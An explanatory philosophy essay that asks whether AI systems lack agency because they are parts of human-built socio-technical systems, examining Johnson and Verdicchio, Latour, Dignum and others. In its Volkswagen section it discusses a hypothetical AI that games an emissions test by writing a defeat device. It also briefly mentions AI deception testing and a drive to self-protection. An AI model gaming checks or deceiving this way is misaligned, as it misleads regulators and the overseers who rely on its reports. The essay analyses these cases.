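# Do AI systems lack agency of their own because they are parts of human-built socio-technical systems?

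## What does the argument claim?

People build AI systems, tell them what to do, power them and repair them. Some philosophers, social scientists and engineers conclude from this that AI systems have no agency (capacity to act) of their own. They argue that AI systems, like knives and pans, are parts of larger arrangements of people and equipment, and that any agency in such an arrangement belongs to the people or, in some versions of the argument, to the arrangement as a whole. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio defend a version of this view.

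An example from a kitchen makes the argument easier to follow. A cook slices onions with a knife and fries them in a pan. We would say that the cook made dinner. The knife and the pan affected the dinner (a blunt knife would have made it worse), but nobody would say that they cooked it.

A server administrator installs updates, restarts a service that has hung and schedules a backup for two in the morning. The backup runs while she sleeps, but most people would still say that she backed up the data and that the server was her means of doing it. *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen*, a text from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, includes a handbook passage in which C.M. Mitchell and D.W. Roberts describe the work left for people in such jobs as filling the gaps between the computer subsystems and making sure that everything still works when conditions change.

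Now the administrator installs an AI agent on the same server and gives it one instruction, to clear her company's backlog of several hundred support tickets. Overnight, the agent looks up accounts, resets passwords, issues some refunds and sends replies. No person chooses which customers get a refund. Unlike in the cook and backup examples, it is not easy to say who answered the customers. It could have been the administrator, who was again asleep, the company, the firm that trained the model, the program, or all of these together. Defenders of the argument hold that this case should get the same kind of answer as the earlier two.

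### What an AI agent consists of

"AI agent" is the industry's term for a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to take in text and produce more text. It cannot reset a password by itself. The operator, here the company that runs the ticket desk, adds instructions that describe the job and its limits, and tools, which are small programs for tasks such as searching customer records or sending an email. The loop is ordinary software that passes the instructions and a ticket to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request for a tool, the loop runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the output marks the job as finished. All this happens on a server, which needs power, cooling and occasional disk replacements.

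The name suggests a fair amount of operational autonomy, meaning how long and how widely a system works without human direction in a given environment. It does not settle whether such a system has agency, because something can have either one without the other. A dishwasher runs for an hour with nobody directing it, and few people would call it an agent on that basis. A kitchen hand whom the chef corrects every half-minute is still an agent, despite having almost no operational autonomy. Operational autonomy also varies with the environment. A program that handles password resets all night might need help within minutes on a contract dispute.

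### Artefacts and the systems around them

A technical artefact is a thing people make for a purpose, and a tool is an artefact that someone is using. Under the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry, an artefact must be produced intentionally, by modifying materials, and for a purpose. Wood shavings fail the first condition because the carver did not intend to make them, and a stick that someone throws for a dog fails the second because no one has modified it. A kitchen knife meets all three. Software may also qualify, though it is not a physical object.

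Not everyone accepts this very wide class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry includes an objection that the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon raised in the 1950s. He considered hammers and knives mere utensils, and reserved the term "technological object" for machines whose operation helps sustain the conditions for their own further operation. Anyone who argues from knives to AI on the grounds that both are "artefacts" is relying on the wider class.

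Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, argued that an artefact's function depends partly on its physical structure and partly on a context of intentional human action. For example, a stick that casts a shadow on a surface becomes a sundial only when people use the shadow to order events or compare stretches of time. Kroes and colleagues concluded that artefacts can have functions but not goals, because a goal belongs to the people who use the artefact as a means. The argument about AI depends heavily on this distinction. However, they reached it by analysing concepts, using clocks and aeroplanes as examples, so it is not a finding about how any particular machine works.

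The same paper compares a tyre, an aeroplane and civil aviation. A tyre on an aeroplane's landing gear does its job without a person taking part. An aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation needs pilots and also laws, economic arrangements and institutions, and Kroes and colleagues call only this third case a socio-technical system, meaning artefacts together with the people, rules and institutions that make them work and give their operation a point. They count as part of the system whatever its intended function requires and a designer could shape. By that test, the ticket desk includes the refund policy and the administrator as well as the server. Their scheme also has a place for systems that need institutions but no human agents, which they fill only with a question mark. An overnight ticket desk might be such a system, or it might only seem to be one if the administrator is overlooked.

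It is not always clear whose purposes such a system serves. Franssen and Kroes, in *Sociotechnical Systems*, observe that transport and energy networks have many users who take part for different reasons. The same is true at the ticket desk, where customers want their money back, the company wants a short queue, and the model's developer wants to sell more usage.

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled how Ken Bamforth, a former miner then training at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire around 1949. In a new seam he found small groups who swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves, with high productivity and few accidents. In the conventional parts of the pit, mechanised "longwall" working had split the job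 into single tasks, each done by one man, and left coordination to supervisors. In 1950 Trist proposed seeing work organisations as socio-technical systems, not simply social ones. The published study, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951), examined the psychological situation of work groups under the mechanised method. The Tavistock researchers were asking how to fit work groups and machines to each other, not whether a machine acts. Kroes and colleagues warn in a footnote that they use the term differently.

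### Senses of agency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, agency in the widest sense is almost everywhere, since anything that changes something else can be said to act. This is causal agency, which means making a difference to what happens. Alarm clocks and speed bumps have it, and so do the knife and the ticket program. Anyone who denies that AI systems have agency must therefore mean agency in some narrower sense.

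Philosophers mostly use "agency" to mean intentional agency, which is acting from intentions, understood as mental states. On the standard theory, for which Donald Davidson laid the groundwork in the 1960s, something is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Suppose you intentionally turn on a light and alert a burglar without meaning to. Alerting him is still something you did, because it resulted from something you meant to do. A noisy server fan could also alert him, but the fan doesn't intend to do anything.

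Whether a language model has intentions depends on what one requires of a mental state. On Daniel Dennett's approach, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system whenever doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach presents no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to artificial systems. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have these.

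Another sense of acting does not require settling this. A cat chasing a bird and ants building a nest act in this sense, but a fire spreading through a house does not, to use a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action. Functional agency is an attempt to capture something like this sense. It means selecting actions for their effects and changing them when the effects change, regardless of what, if anything, is going on in a mind. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), gives the example of a Mr Jones who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the grass needed no water, he would presumably leave the sprinkler off. On this account, it is enough that he behaves as if he had preferences about the grass.

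A stricter proposal requires self-maintenance, which means that a system produces and repairs the parts and conditions it needs to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues, in a 2009 paper discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on agency, credit bacteria with a minimal kind of agency partly for this reason and deny it to artificial systems. Their account excludes AI even though it does not require an agent to have a mind. So "AI has no agency" can mean several things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and then claim another.

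### The argument and its four inferences

Written out in full, with "agency" in the intentional or the functional sense, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI system works only as part of a socio-technical system, and only the whole system acts.
2. An AI system is a tool, as a knife is, and a knife has no agency.
3. People built the AI system and set its goals.
4. People keep the AI system running, and without them it would stop.
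5. Anything that fits this description has no agency of its own.
6. Therefore AI systems have no agency of their own.

Dignum (2022) makes several of these claims in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper on the responsible use of AI. She compares an algorithm to a recipe, which cannot turn into an apple pie by itself. The pie depends as much on the baker's skill and the choice of ingredients. She adds that AI systems are artefacts that people make for some purpose, and that they seem to run autonomously only because enough people collect and classify data and maintain the system. The recipe comparison fits a model stored on a disk better than it fits the ticket desk, where a running program does carry out the steps. Her examples of what AI can do, recognising cats in videos and cancer cells in scans, also involve far less operational autonomy than handling support tickets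 overnight.

Premise 5 needs the most scrutiny, and people usually leave it out when they give the argument in conversation. It can mean that the four facts rule out agency only when they all hold together, in which case an example of an agent that fits just one of them does not refute the argument. Or it can mean that any one of the facts is enough. Then there are four arguments, each with its own unstated premise.

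| Inference | Where it starts | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole | The AI system works only within a larger system | If only the whole acts, no part has agency of its own |
| From likeness | An AI system is a tool like a knife | Tools do not differ in any way that matters to agency |
| From origin | People built it and set its goals | Nothing has agency if others made it and gave it its goals |
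| From dependence | People power and repair it | Nothing has agency if it would stop without others |

The four are independent of one another, as ordinary cases show. An airline pilot can do her job only within civil aviation, yet nobody built her and she is not a tool. A stone becomes a tool when someone hammers with it, though nobody made it. A grape variety that a breeder produced may seed itself outside the vineyard and spread without help, so something can originate with people without depending on them. A sanctuary owl with a broken wing depends on people for every meal, but nobody built it.

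Origin and dependence are the easiest pair to confuse, since so many things both come from people and depend on them. The seedless grape, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber uses as an example of a biological artefact, came from breeders and needs growers to propagate it. For AI, the difference has practical consequences. If an AI system one day ordered and fitted its own replacement disks, it would depend on people somewhat less, but its origin would not change. If training turned out to have left a model with a goal that nobody intended, that would bear on the inference from origin, but the model would still need electricity.

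### Two conclusions that people confuse

"It's only a tool" can mean either that AI systems have no agency or that people remain responsible for what AI systems do. Neither claim entails the other. When a dog bites a postman, the dog has acted, and its owner may still have to pay. A landslide has no agency, and there may be nobody to blame for it. Even when people designed the technology, it can be hard to find the person responsible. Individual engineers often fail to meet the usual conditions for responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on technology lists as freedom to act, knowledge and causality. So showing that an AI system has no agency would not show that a person is responsible for the damage.

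Dignum emphasises responsibility. She holds that the social part of the system can and should take responsibility, and that ethical AI gives people and organisations more of it. She could keep that position even if the ticket program had functional agency. Someone can also attribute agency to AI systems without holding them responsible for anything. Christian List argued in 2025 that some AI systems could count as genuine intentional agents if that is the best interpretation of their behaviour, and the encyclopedia points out that such accounts leave open whether the systems could bear responsibility. If the program refunds the wrong customer, the company may have to correct the mistake whether or not the program has agency.

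## How have its defenders put it?

The fullest academic version of the argument began as a reply to public alarm about AI. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could get out of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a superintelligence as a machine far more capable than people that sets its own goals and leaves humans irrelevant or extinct. Johnson and Verdicchio replied in *AI Anxiety* that there are good reasons to worry, but that we should worry about the people who invest in AI, design it and decide where to install it. They thought the alarmists had overlooked these people.

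### Programs and AI systems

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish an AI program from an AI system. A program is lines of code, which by themselves change nothing outside a computer. An AI system is the code together with the people and institutions around it, including those who install it, supply its data, watch over it and use its output, and those whose practices give the output a meaning. A trading program, for example, needs a stock exchange to trade on.

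In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) apply the distinction to a military drone. The drone's program may select targets and fire under certain conditions, but people still decide whether to launch it, what input to give it at the start and when to call it back. Even if software handles the return to base, somebody has decided to send the drone out. A strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Similarly, at the ticket desk, a changed number in a database is a refund only because the company, the bank and the customer accept it as money.

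They call the habit of leaving these people out "sociotechnical blindness." It means overlooking both the people who run a system today and the decisions that produced it, such as which research to fund and what hardware to connect to the program. They say people with this blindness can easily imagine a future AI that runs without humans, because they overlook every decision that humans would have to make to create it.

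Their best example comes from a later paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024), which discusses a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The wording was deliberately gender-neutral, yet a social network showed it to fewer women than men. The network's software auctions each chance to show an advertisement, and younger women cost more to reach because companies selling products prize them as customers. Nobody would have found a rule about women in the code. The result came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets, ideas about who buys what, and the network's commercial decisions.

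This is good evidence that code alone does not explain an AI system's effects, but weaker evidence that the system lacks agency. If a person had placed the same advertisement with the same budget, we would also have to mention the rival bidders to explain why so few women saw it, but that person would still have acted.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Johnson and Verdicchio blame much of the confusion about AI on the word "autonomous". To explain what engineers mean by it, they imagine a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on certain criteria. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks its owner to choose, while another picks the first in alphabetical order or chooses at random. The version that does not ask is more autonomous. But running without help is not enough to make a program autonomous, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers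 also does that.

The programmer settled every step of the prime-number program in advance, whereas what the trading program does depends on data that arrive while it runs. An artefact has this kind of autonomy, which is close to operational autonomy, to the extent that its course of action is set while it runs, in response to its environment and without a person stepping in. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor has more of it than one on a timer, which the owner has to switch off when it rains.

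Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, and people usually connect it with freedom. Johnson and Verdicchio borrow a contrast from Kant. Leaves turn towards the sun according to laws of nature, but a person who keeps a promise acts according to her idea of a law, and could have broken the promise. They think non-experts who hear about autonomous machines imagine something with this kind of freedom and interests of its own. They accuse the AI researcher Steve Omohundro of a similar mistake, for attributing to a chess robot a drive to protect itself.

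They also argue that people set the limits of whatever autonomy a machine has. Nobody can predict the exact path of a Roomba robot vacuum, but we can be sure it will not fly, because it has no parts for flying. In their view, learning does not remove such limits. A Microsoft chatbot on Twitter learned racial slurs from users and repeated them, but it did not learn to use internet banking.

The point holds well for the Roomba, whose wheels and brushes can do very little. An AI agent's limits depend on its tools, and they are very loose if one of those tools runs whatever code the model writes. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly reply that somebody supplied the tool. But that would show only that people set the outer limits, not that they chose what the agent did within them.

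### The Volkswagen fraud

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that diesel cars Volkswagen had sold in the United States contained a "defeat device", the legal term for something that bypasses or disables part of a vehicle's emissions controls. The device was software that used sensors to detect when a car was being tested, and then switched on equipment that reduced emissions. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

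Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the Volkswagen emissions fraud to examine who or what acts when people act with technology. The software had causal agency, since this fraud could not have happened without it. But as far as they know, nobody suggested that the software was responsible. People focused on the engineers and top management, who had intentional agency. On one account, the engineers realised that the engines would never meet the EPA's standards without significant investment, did not want to tell their superiors, and added the software on their own. Top management may not have intended to break the law, but it had set goals that the engineers could not meet at the same time and created a culture in which they feared failure.

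Neither kind of agency covers the whole event. Causal agency leaves out what people were trying to do, and intentional agency leaves out what the software contributed. Johnson and Verdicchio think that simply adding the two would also miss how they interact, because the device helped to shape what the engineers intended. They therefore propose "triadic agency", which has three roles:

- **The user** wants to achieve a goal and delegates the task to a designer. At Volkswagen this was top management. "User" here means whoever commissions the artefact, so it does not mean the motorist.
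- **The designer** makes an artefact that will achieve the goal. This was the engineers' role.
- **The artefact** supplies the causal power that the other two lack. This was the defeat device.

On this account all three belong to the agency that produced the fraud, although only the people in it had intentions.

### An AI that designs the cheating software

Johnson and Verdicchio then change the story so that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI that can design software. Management gives it the goal of passing the EPA test without making the car more expensive, and the AI eventually reports success. Later the EPA finds that the AI has written a defeat device much like the real one, although no person at the company chose to cheat in this way.

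The AI now occupies the designer's place in the triad, but Johnson and Verdicchio deny that it takes over the engineers' intentional agency. They argue that it is software running on a computer, and that crediting it with human intentions would mean leaping across an "ontological chasm" (a difference in basic kind) between computational artefacts and sentient beings. On their view, the AI therefore cannot be malicious or negligent.

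To find out who was at fault, they go back to the making of the AI. In this earlier triad, management is again the user, human software engineers are the designers, and their programming tools are the artefacts. We can then ask whether management wanted an AI that would solve problems by legal or illegal means, and whether the engineers ignored an instruction to keep it within the law or never asked where it would operate.

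This is a sensible way to find the people involved, but it puts an AI that does an engineer's job in the same category as an alarm clock, because their scheme has nothing between causal agency and human intentions. The AI in their story arrives at a design because that design passes the test. If the EPA had measured emissions on the road instead, the AI would presumably have arrived at a different design. That would be functional agency, which an argument about mental states does not rule out. The defeat device, by contrast, would keep adjusting the valves during tests even if this no longer helped the car pass.

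### A superintelligence in all three roles

In the last version, which Johnson and Verdicchio call the endpoint case, a superintelligence with human-like desires and intentions fills all three roles in the triad (user, designer and artefact), so no person remains in it. The superintelligence gives itself the goal of passing the test, designs a solution and embodies it.

Johnson and Verdicchio assume that AI is computational and intentions are not, so the two differ in kind. They deny that AI has intentional agency on this basis, both here and in the previous version of the story. Their assumption conflicts with computationalism, the view that human mental processes are computations, which a computer could therefore reproduce, at least in theory. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, and they do not claim that technology could never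 produce a machine with intentions. They add that those who predict such machines cannot provide evidence that they are possible either.

Johnson and Verdicchio treat the AI designer as having no intentions, but if neither side has the evidence, the natural response is to leave the question open. They could say that anyone who attributes intentions to a machine bears the burden of proof. Few people would object to that for a thermostat, but it is much less clear for a machine that does the work of a team of engineers. In *AI Anxiety* they make a different point, that even if computationalism were true, people would have to decide to treat some state of a computer as comparable to human autonomy. That may be so, but deciding what to call the state would not settle what it is.

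Their position on responsibility does not depend on the premise. They hold that even at the endpoint, somebody at some stage built the technology and delegated goals to it, and that one can trace responsibility back to those people, though with difficulty.

Johnson and Verdicchio's conclusion about agency is also more modest than "AI has no agency". They write that "agency is triadic while responsibility is always ascribed to humans". They say explicitly that the agency behind such events is not exclusively human, and that no member of the triad could have produced the result alone. Volkswagen's managers could not have committed this fraud without the software, so if needing the other members were enough to deprive something of agency, the managers would have none either. A reader can cite Johnson and Verdicchio for the claim that AI lacks *intentional* agency, but only if she also accepts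 the premise they cannot prove.

### Johnson's paper of 2006

The triad is older than the Volkswagen scandal. It appears in Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006), which asks whether computers could be moral agents, meaning agents whose actions we can judge morally as their own. This is a narrower question than whether they have agency of any kind. Johnson takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action:

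1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, for example by moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks that computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except the first, because they lack an intending to act. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal states cause an outward event that harms a patient, but the computer has not formed an intending to act. Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary and both see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. According to Johnson, the difference is that John formed an intending to act,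 and this came from his freedom.

She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. She also considers the objection that some computers are non-deterministic too, so their inputs and programs do not fix what they will do. She answers that we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. Yet she concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. If we cannot tell whether two kinds of indeterminacy are alike, we can hardly say that they will always differ. Twelve years later, Johnson and Verdicchio no longer claimed that computers could never be such agents.

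Another difference is that Johnson allowed in the earlier paper that computers have intentionality, in the thin sense that their designers have poised them to respond to inputs in certain ways. A search engine is poised to turn typed words into results, and a landmine to explode under pressure. On that account, designer, artefact and user each contribute intentionality to what happens. In the 2018 paper, the artefact contributes only causal power, and talk of its intentions is a metaphor.

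Johnson follows the landmine with her most relevant example, a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm (self-spreading malicious software) in each one. The program learns from its attempts, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson sees no important difference from the landmine, because the program learns as people programmed it to and those who released it took a risk. This seems right about a program that finds better methods for a goal people gave it, but she does not discuss one that ends up with a goal nobody gave it.

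Johnson had a practical reason for insisting on this. She feared that if people regarded computers as independent moral agents, they would overlook those who build and deploy them, and would come to believe that technology develops by a logic of its own which nobody can change. Her fear is reasonable, but believing in machine agency could have those effects even if the belief is true.

### Recent versions

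The website AI Myths has brought the idea of sociotechnical blindness to a wider public. It explains that behind the headline "AI can now design cities", researchers had used machine learning to analyse which streets people find beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly ones. Readers who know this are more likely to ask whose tastes were surveyed. The site also objects that describing AI as acting by itself hides the work of people who label data and correct errors.

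Rehak (2025) argues more directly against AI agency in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, a paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. On this view, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. If a chatbot gives different answers to the same question, it does so because its developers built in random parameters. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it, as they would any tool.

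This is a strict definition. A dog that bites a postman would probably not meet it, since we do not hold dogs responsible. Rehak also makes some empirical claims, in particular that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, but he reports no test of this.

Rehak limits his claim to as long as there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can truly learn autonomously and think abstractly, and that has creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. He counts all existing systems, including large language models, as "narrow" AI, which is useful only for the tasks its designers had in mind. A chess program, for instance, cannot generate images. This description fits language models less well, since people use the same model to answer customers, translate contracts and write software. Rehak replies that people can apply such a model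 anywhere because it will always return some response, but that this does not make it meaningfully general-purpose.

Rehak also concedes less with this condition than he appears to. He defines AGI as having motivation and consciousness, so he comes close to saying that AI will lack agency until it has the main components of agency. A system could take over most office work without meeting that condition.

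Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, in response to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan describes three ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and defends the last. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness" and "self-reflexivity" (roughly, regulating one's own conduct and reflecting on it), and that machines currently cannot do this. Margaryan also rejects the term "collaboration", because collaborators must be capable of comparable kinds of intentional action or moral responsibility.

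Margaryan says little about how to check a machine for these four capacities. Margaryan also mixes description with recommendation, writing that AI is a tool and that it should remain firmly under human control. If being a tool guaranteed human control, there would be no need to recommend it.

Ronacher (2026) is a programmer who created Flask, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and works with AI coding tools every day. In *Clanker*, he says he dislikes the word "agent" because an agent decides, negotiates and can take the blame. He prefers "clanker", which sounds like machinery. He argues that what people call an agent is only a model in a "boring tool loop", and that the agency is in the person and in the organisation that deployed it. In his view, if his coding tool opens a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code), he opened it, and if your tool deletes your database,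 you were at fault.

Ronacher's reason is that phrases such as "the agent decided" let responsibility disappear. He is probably right, but his examples only show who should answer for the result. They don't establish who acted, because people can be answerable for things they didn't do, as dog owners are for what their dogs do. The pull request is also an easy case, because he was using the tool for his own work. At the ticket desk, by contrast, the administrator was asleep and the company had not considered any of the individual refunds. Ronacher accepts that we should draw a different line if future systems have lasting interests, the capacity to suffer, agency and the ability to carry responsibility.

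### Which inferences they use

All five authors use the inference from likeness, but they differ on the other three. Most also rely on a claim outside the four inferences, that the machine lacks something internal. Johnson says it lacks an intending to act, Johnson and Verdicchio say it lacks intentions, Rehak says it lacks a conscious decision, and Margaryan says it lacks forethought and self-reflection. Ronacher relies more on the question of who should take the blame.

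| | From the whole | From likeness | From origin | From dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Yes: designer, artefact and user act as one | Yes: a program that learns is like a landmine | Yes: it learns as people programmed it to | In part: it does nothing until someone deploys it |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Yes: results come from code and people together | In part: a robot has limits like a Roomba's | Yes: its goals go back to a human designer | Yes: people maintain the machines and institutions |
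| Rehak | No | Yes: AI systems are complex tools | Yes: their "intentions" come from outside | In part: operators adjust and correct them |
| Margaryan | No | Yes: AI is an advanced tool | In part: the goals are the user's | No |
| Ronacher | No: agency lies with the people who deploy it | Yes: he compares it to a compiler, a car and a drill | In part: prompts and training steer it | No |

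## When a person acts with a tool, who or what is the agent?

According to the inference from the whole, an AI system has no agency of its own because it works only inside a larger system, and only the larger system acts. Whether this is right depends on who or what acts when people and artefacts do something together. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about that even for simple tools, and several have argued about it using the example of a gun.

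### The person alone

The National Rifle Association, which opposes limits on gun sales in the United States, has a slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. The slogan reflects the idea that technology is morally neutral. According to Heyndels, philosophers seldom defend this idea explicitly, but Joseph Pitt is a clear exception. In a 2014 article with the slogan in its title, Pitt accepted that people build artefacts with ends in mind but argued that the values belong to the people rather than the artefacts. He took values to be what motivates human action, and he thought nobody could say which observable features of an object, such as a gun's barrel or firing pin, would identify a value in it.

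One reply to Pitt is that an object's material form can keep a value in force for decades. Steps at a library entrance keep wheelchair users out, whatever the librarians now intend. This would show that the steps are not neutral, but not that they act, except in the causal sense.

Pitt's thesis is about values, so it applies to agency only with the further claim that nothing without motives can act. With that claim added, the cook made the dinner and the knife did not. But that is because the knife has no motives, and it would have none even if it were part of no system. His answer also conflicts with the inference from the whole, because if only the person acts, it is false that only the whole acts. People who say both that "the agency lies with the humans" and that "only the socio-technical system acts" are combining two incompatible views.

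### The person and the tool together

The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour rejected both the NRA's slogan and the opposite slogan, that guns kill people. In *On Technical Mediation*, Latour (1994) set out to "give activity back to objects", and he developed the gun example in a later chapter, *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*. He admits to caricaturing both sides. Gun-control campaigners know that guns don't kill by themselves, but think that carrying one changes a person, so that somebody who would only have been angry may become a criminal. The NRA accepts that a gun makes a killing quicker but holds that it leaves the killer's character as it was.

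Latour thinks both sides wrongly treat the person and the gun as fixed before they come together. In his account, someone has a goal, such as hurting an enemy, but can't reach it directly, perhaps because he is not strong enough. He picks up a gun, and one of three things may follow. He may return to his original goal, in which case the gun was only a tool, as the NRA holds. He may drift towards what the gun is made for, as the campaigners fear. Or he may form a new goal that matches neither his original one nor the gun's function, as when a man who only wanted to injure someone wants to kill once he is holding the gun. Latour calls this change of goals "translation", and says the actor is then a "citizen-gun" rather than the citizen or the gun alone. He adds that the gun changes too, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when someone aims it at a person.

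In a second example from the same chapter, a chimpanzee wants a banana, picks up a stick, finds it too blunt and sharpens it. Latour insists on a plural verb when he says that the chimpanzee and the sharp stick *reach* the banana. He makes the same point about aviation: "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." On this view, flying belongs to the whole association of planes, pilots, airports and launch pads.

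Actor-network theory, the approach to studying technology that Latour helped to found, generalises from such cases. It counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor, or "actant", including a door closer or a mug. The editors who reprinted Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explain this as meaning that material things push back on people, and that a sociologist who leaves them out will misdescribe what happened. It does not mean that machines think as people do or decide how to act. The theory therefore attributes causal agency to artefacts.

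A defender of the argument therefore cannot use Latour to show that AI systems have no agency. By his test, both the ticket program and the fan that cools the server have it. She also cannot use him to show that agency belongs to people, because he writes that action is "not a property of humans but of an association of actants". He allows us to name one actor as the prime mover, but says that explaining the action still requires all the others.

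His test is also too coarse for this case. A customer who phones the company uses the telephone to talk to a clerk, while one who writes to the ticket program gets an answer that no clerk wrote, and may change her plans because of it. Both the telephone and the program make a difference, so both are actants, but only the program adds new sentences to the exchange, whether or not it means anything by them.

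Anyone who says that only the whole acts has to specify which whole, and Latour's method allows several answers. He describes an overhead projector that a lecturer hardly notices until it breaks down. When repairers gather round it, what had counted as one thing, or as nothing at all, becomes a lens, a bulb and a group of people. The number of actors depends on whether the equipment works and on what someone is trying to explain. Similarly, the manager at the ticket desk may speak of "the system" as one thing until a customer receives two refunds. She then has to distinguish the model, the payment tool, the refund policy and the bank.

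### Agency as an attribution

A third group of writers holds that where agency is located depends entirely on how people treat one another and their machines. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) criticise AI researchers for treating agency as something a system simply has to some degree. They examined six influential definitions from the 1990s. All six required some control over behaviour, and five located agency purely in the individual system. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition included anything like an obligation to others.

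In place of these definitions, Timaite and Castelle adopt an account from linguistic anthropology on which agency has two dimensions:

- **Flexibility** is the capacity to determine behaviour, to design it so that it accomplishes something, and to anticipate how others will react.
- **Accountability** concerns how others respond. They may praise or blame the behaviour, recognise a right to it, or hold that there was a duty to do it.

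Accountability needs at least two parties, so no one can find agency by inspecting a system in isolation. As evidence that attributions of agency vary, Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment in which people answered a questionnaire after talking with a chatbot. Some regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. In an institutional example, California licensed driverless cars to act within a limited domain and has also revoked such permission.

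They also share Johnson's fear that talk of machine agency will obscure the people behind the machines, and add that companies have an incentive to encourage such talk because it can shift blame away from them. The sociologist Monica Casper raised a similar objection to actor-network theory in 1994.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman combined this worry with a stronger claim. According to a summary of one of her talks, which Cole (1997) forwarded to a mailing list, she held that artefacts have agency only within networks that include human agents, and that machines derive their agency from people. She thought it morally and politically unwise to define agency so that people and machines have the same kind. In a later essay on autonomous weapons, Suchman and Jutta Weber treated autonomy as an effect of practices that join people and machines or distinguish between them, and rejected the idea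 that it is a capacity inside a machine.

Attribution matters for how a society assigns blame, but it does not support the unqualified claim that AI systems lack agency. Timaite and Castelle write that, by their own standards, language models are agents for one group, the safety researchers who test them for deception and already treat them as accountable. They expect the idea of AI agency to become coherent once people or courts consistently hold such systems to account. On this view, an AI system could gain agency without itself changing.

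That would be a strange result for functional agency. If two customers disagree about whether the ticket program is an agent, their disagreement doesn't affect whether the program would stop offering vouchers if vouchers stopped closing tickets. The company can find out by changing the vouchers so that they no longer close tickets and running the program again. Most of the capacities in Timaite and Castelle's first dimension, flexibility, also seem testable in this way. They are right that the company could not learn from such a test whom to blame.

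### The cook is a part too

None of the three answers supports the inference that AI systems lack agency of their own because they are parts of a larger whole. Volkswagen's managers could not have committed their fraud without the software, just as the cook could not have made dinner without the knife, the pan, the gas supply and the people who grew the onions. If dinner is the work of the whole kitchen and only wholes act, then the cook did not act either.

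A defender could accept this, as a follower of Latour might. But then the conclusion that AI systems have no agency of their own is no more interesting than the conclusion that cooks have none, and it gives no reason to attribute the agency to people.

Most defenders will instead say that the cook contributes something the pan does not, such as a desire to eat or an understanding of what dinner is for. Suchman's claim that human agency is fundamental is a premise of this type. It may well be true, but it would make the appeal to a larger system unnecessary. If only people supply goals or intentions, and agency requires these, then AI systems lack agency whether or not they are parts of anything.

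A cook in a large restaurant is also a direct counterexample, because she is both a part of the kitchen brigade and an agent. Each cook in the brigade runs one station. The cook on the fish station has not chosen the menu, does not meet the diners and never produces a whole meal. Her work makes sense only because others are preparing the sauce and the vegetables. Yet when she sees that a fillet is thinner than usual, she takes it off the heat early.

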